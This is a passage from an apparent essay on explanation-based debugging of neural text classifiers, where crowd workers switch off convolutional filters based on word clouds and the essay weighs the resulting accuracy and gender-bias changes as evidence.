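One of the classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of the prominent words for atheism were the names of people who posted there, such as "Keith" and "Gregg". Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 filters on average. The F1 score then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects, where the names were of no use.

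This is stronger evidence than a highlight that looks right, because the result could have been different. If a filter really responds to the names of regular posters, switching it off should lower accuracy somewhat on the newsgroup and raise it elsewhere, and that is what happened. If the clouds had shown the wrong phrases, the workers would in effect have switched off filters at random, and there would have been no reason to expect this pattern. A reader who finds "acid" and "monomer" plausible makes no prediction about the network that could turn out to be wrong.

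Some of the edits failed. The workers' choices reduced two measures of gender bias in a classifier that told surgeons from nurses by their biographies, from 0.250 to 0.163 and from 0.338 to 0.149. But measuring an edited classifier of abusive messages showed that the same procedure had increased its bias. Many of its filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept them. When one annotator switched off every filter that involved gender words, the bias fell on nearly all measures, but the F1 score dropped by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another.

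Some of the improvement may come from retraining the last layer rather than from the word clouds. A good control would switch off the same number of filters at random and retrain in the same way. A feasibility test by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues comes close to this. Switching off the ten filters that workers had rated highest hurt accuracy much more than switching off the ten they had rated lowest. On restaurant reviews, switching off the lowest-rated ten even improved accuracy slightly.

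The results are also weaker evidence about LRP than they seem. In a network with max pooling, tracing a filter back to the text only means finding the phrase that the pooling selected, which hardly uses the difficult parts of LRP. The feasibility test went less well on Bi-LSTMs, and the researchers suspect that their word clouds didn't accurately show what the Bi-LSTM features respond to. Tracing isn't this simple in Shajalal and colleagues' Bi-LSTM or in their convolutional network with average pooling.

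A developer could still try the method on the convolutional network. They could train it on patents from some law firms, switch off the filters whose word clouds consist of drafting phrases, and test whether accuracy rises on patents from other firms.
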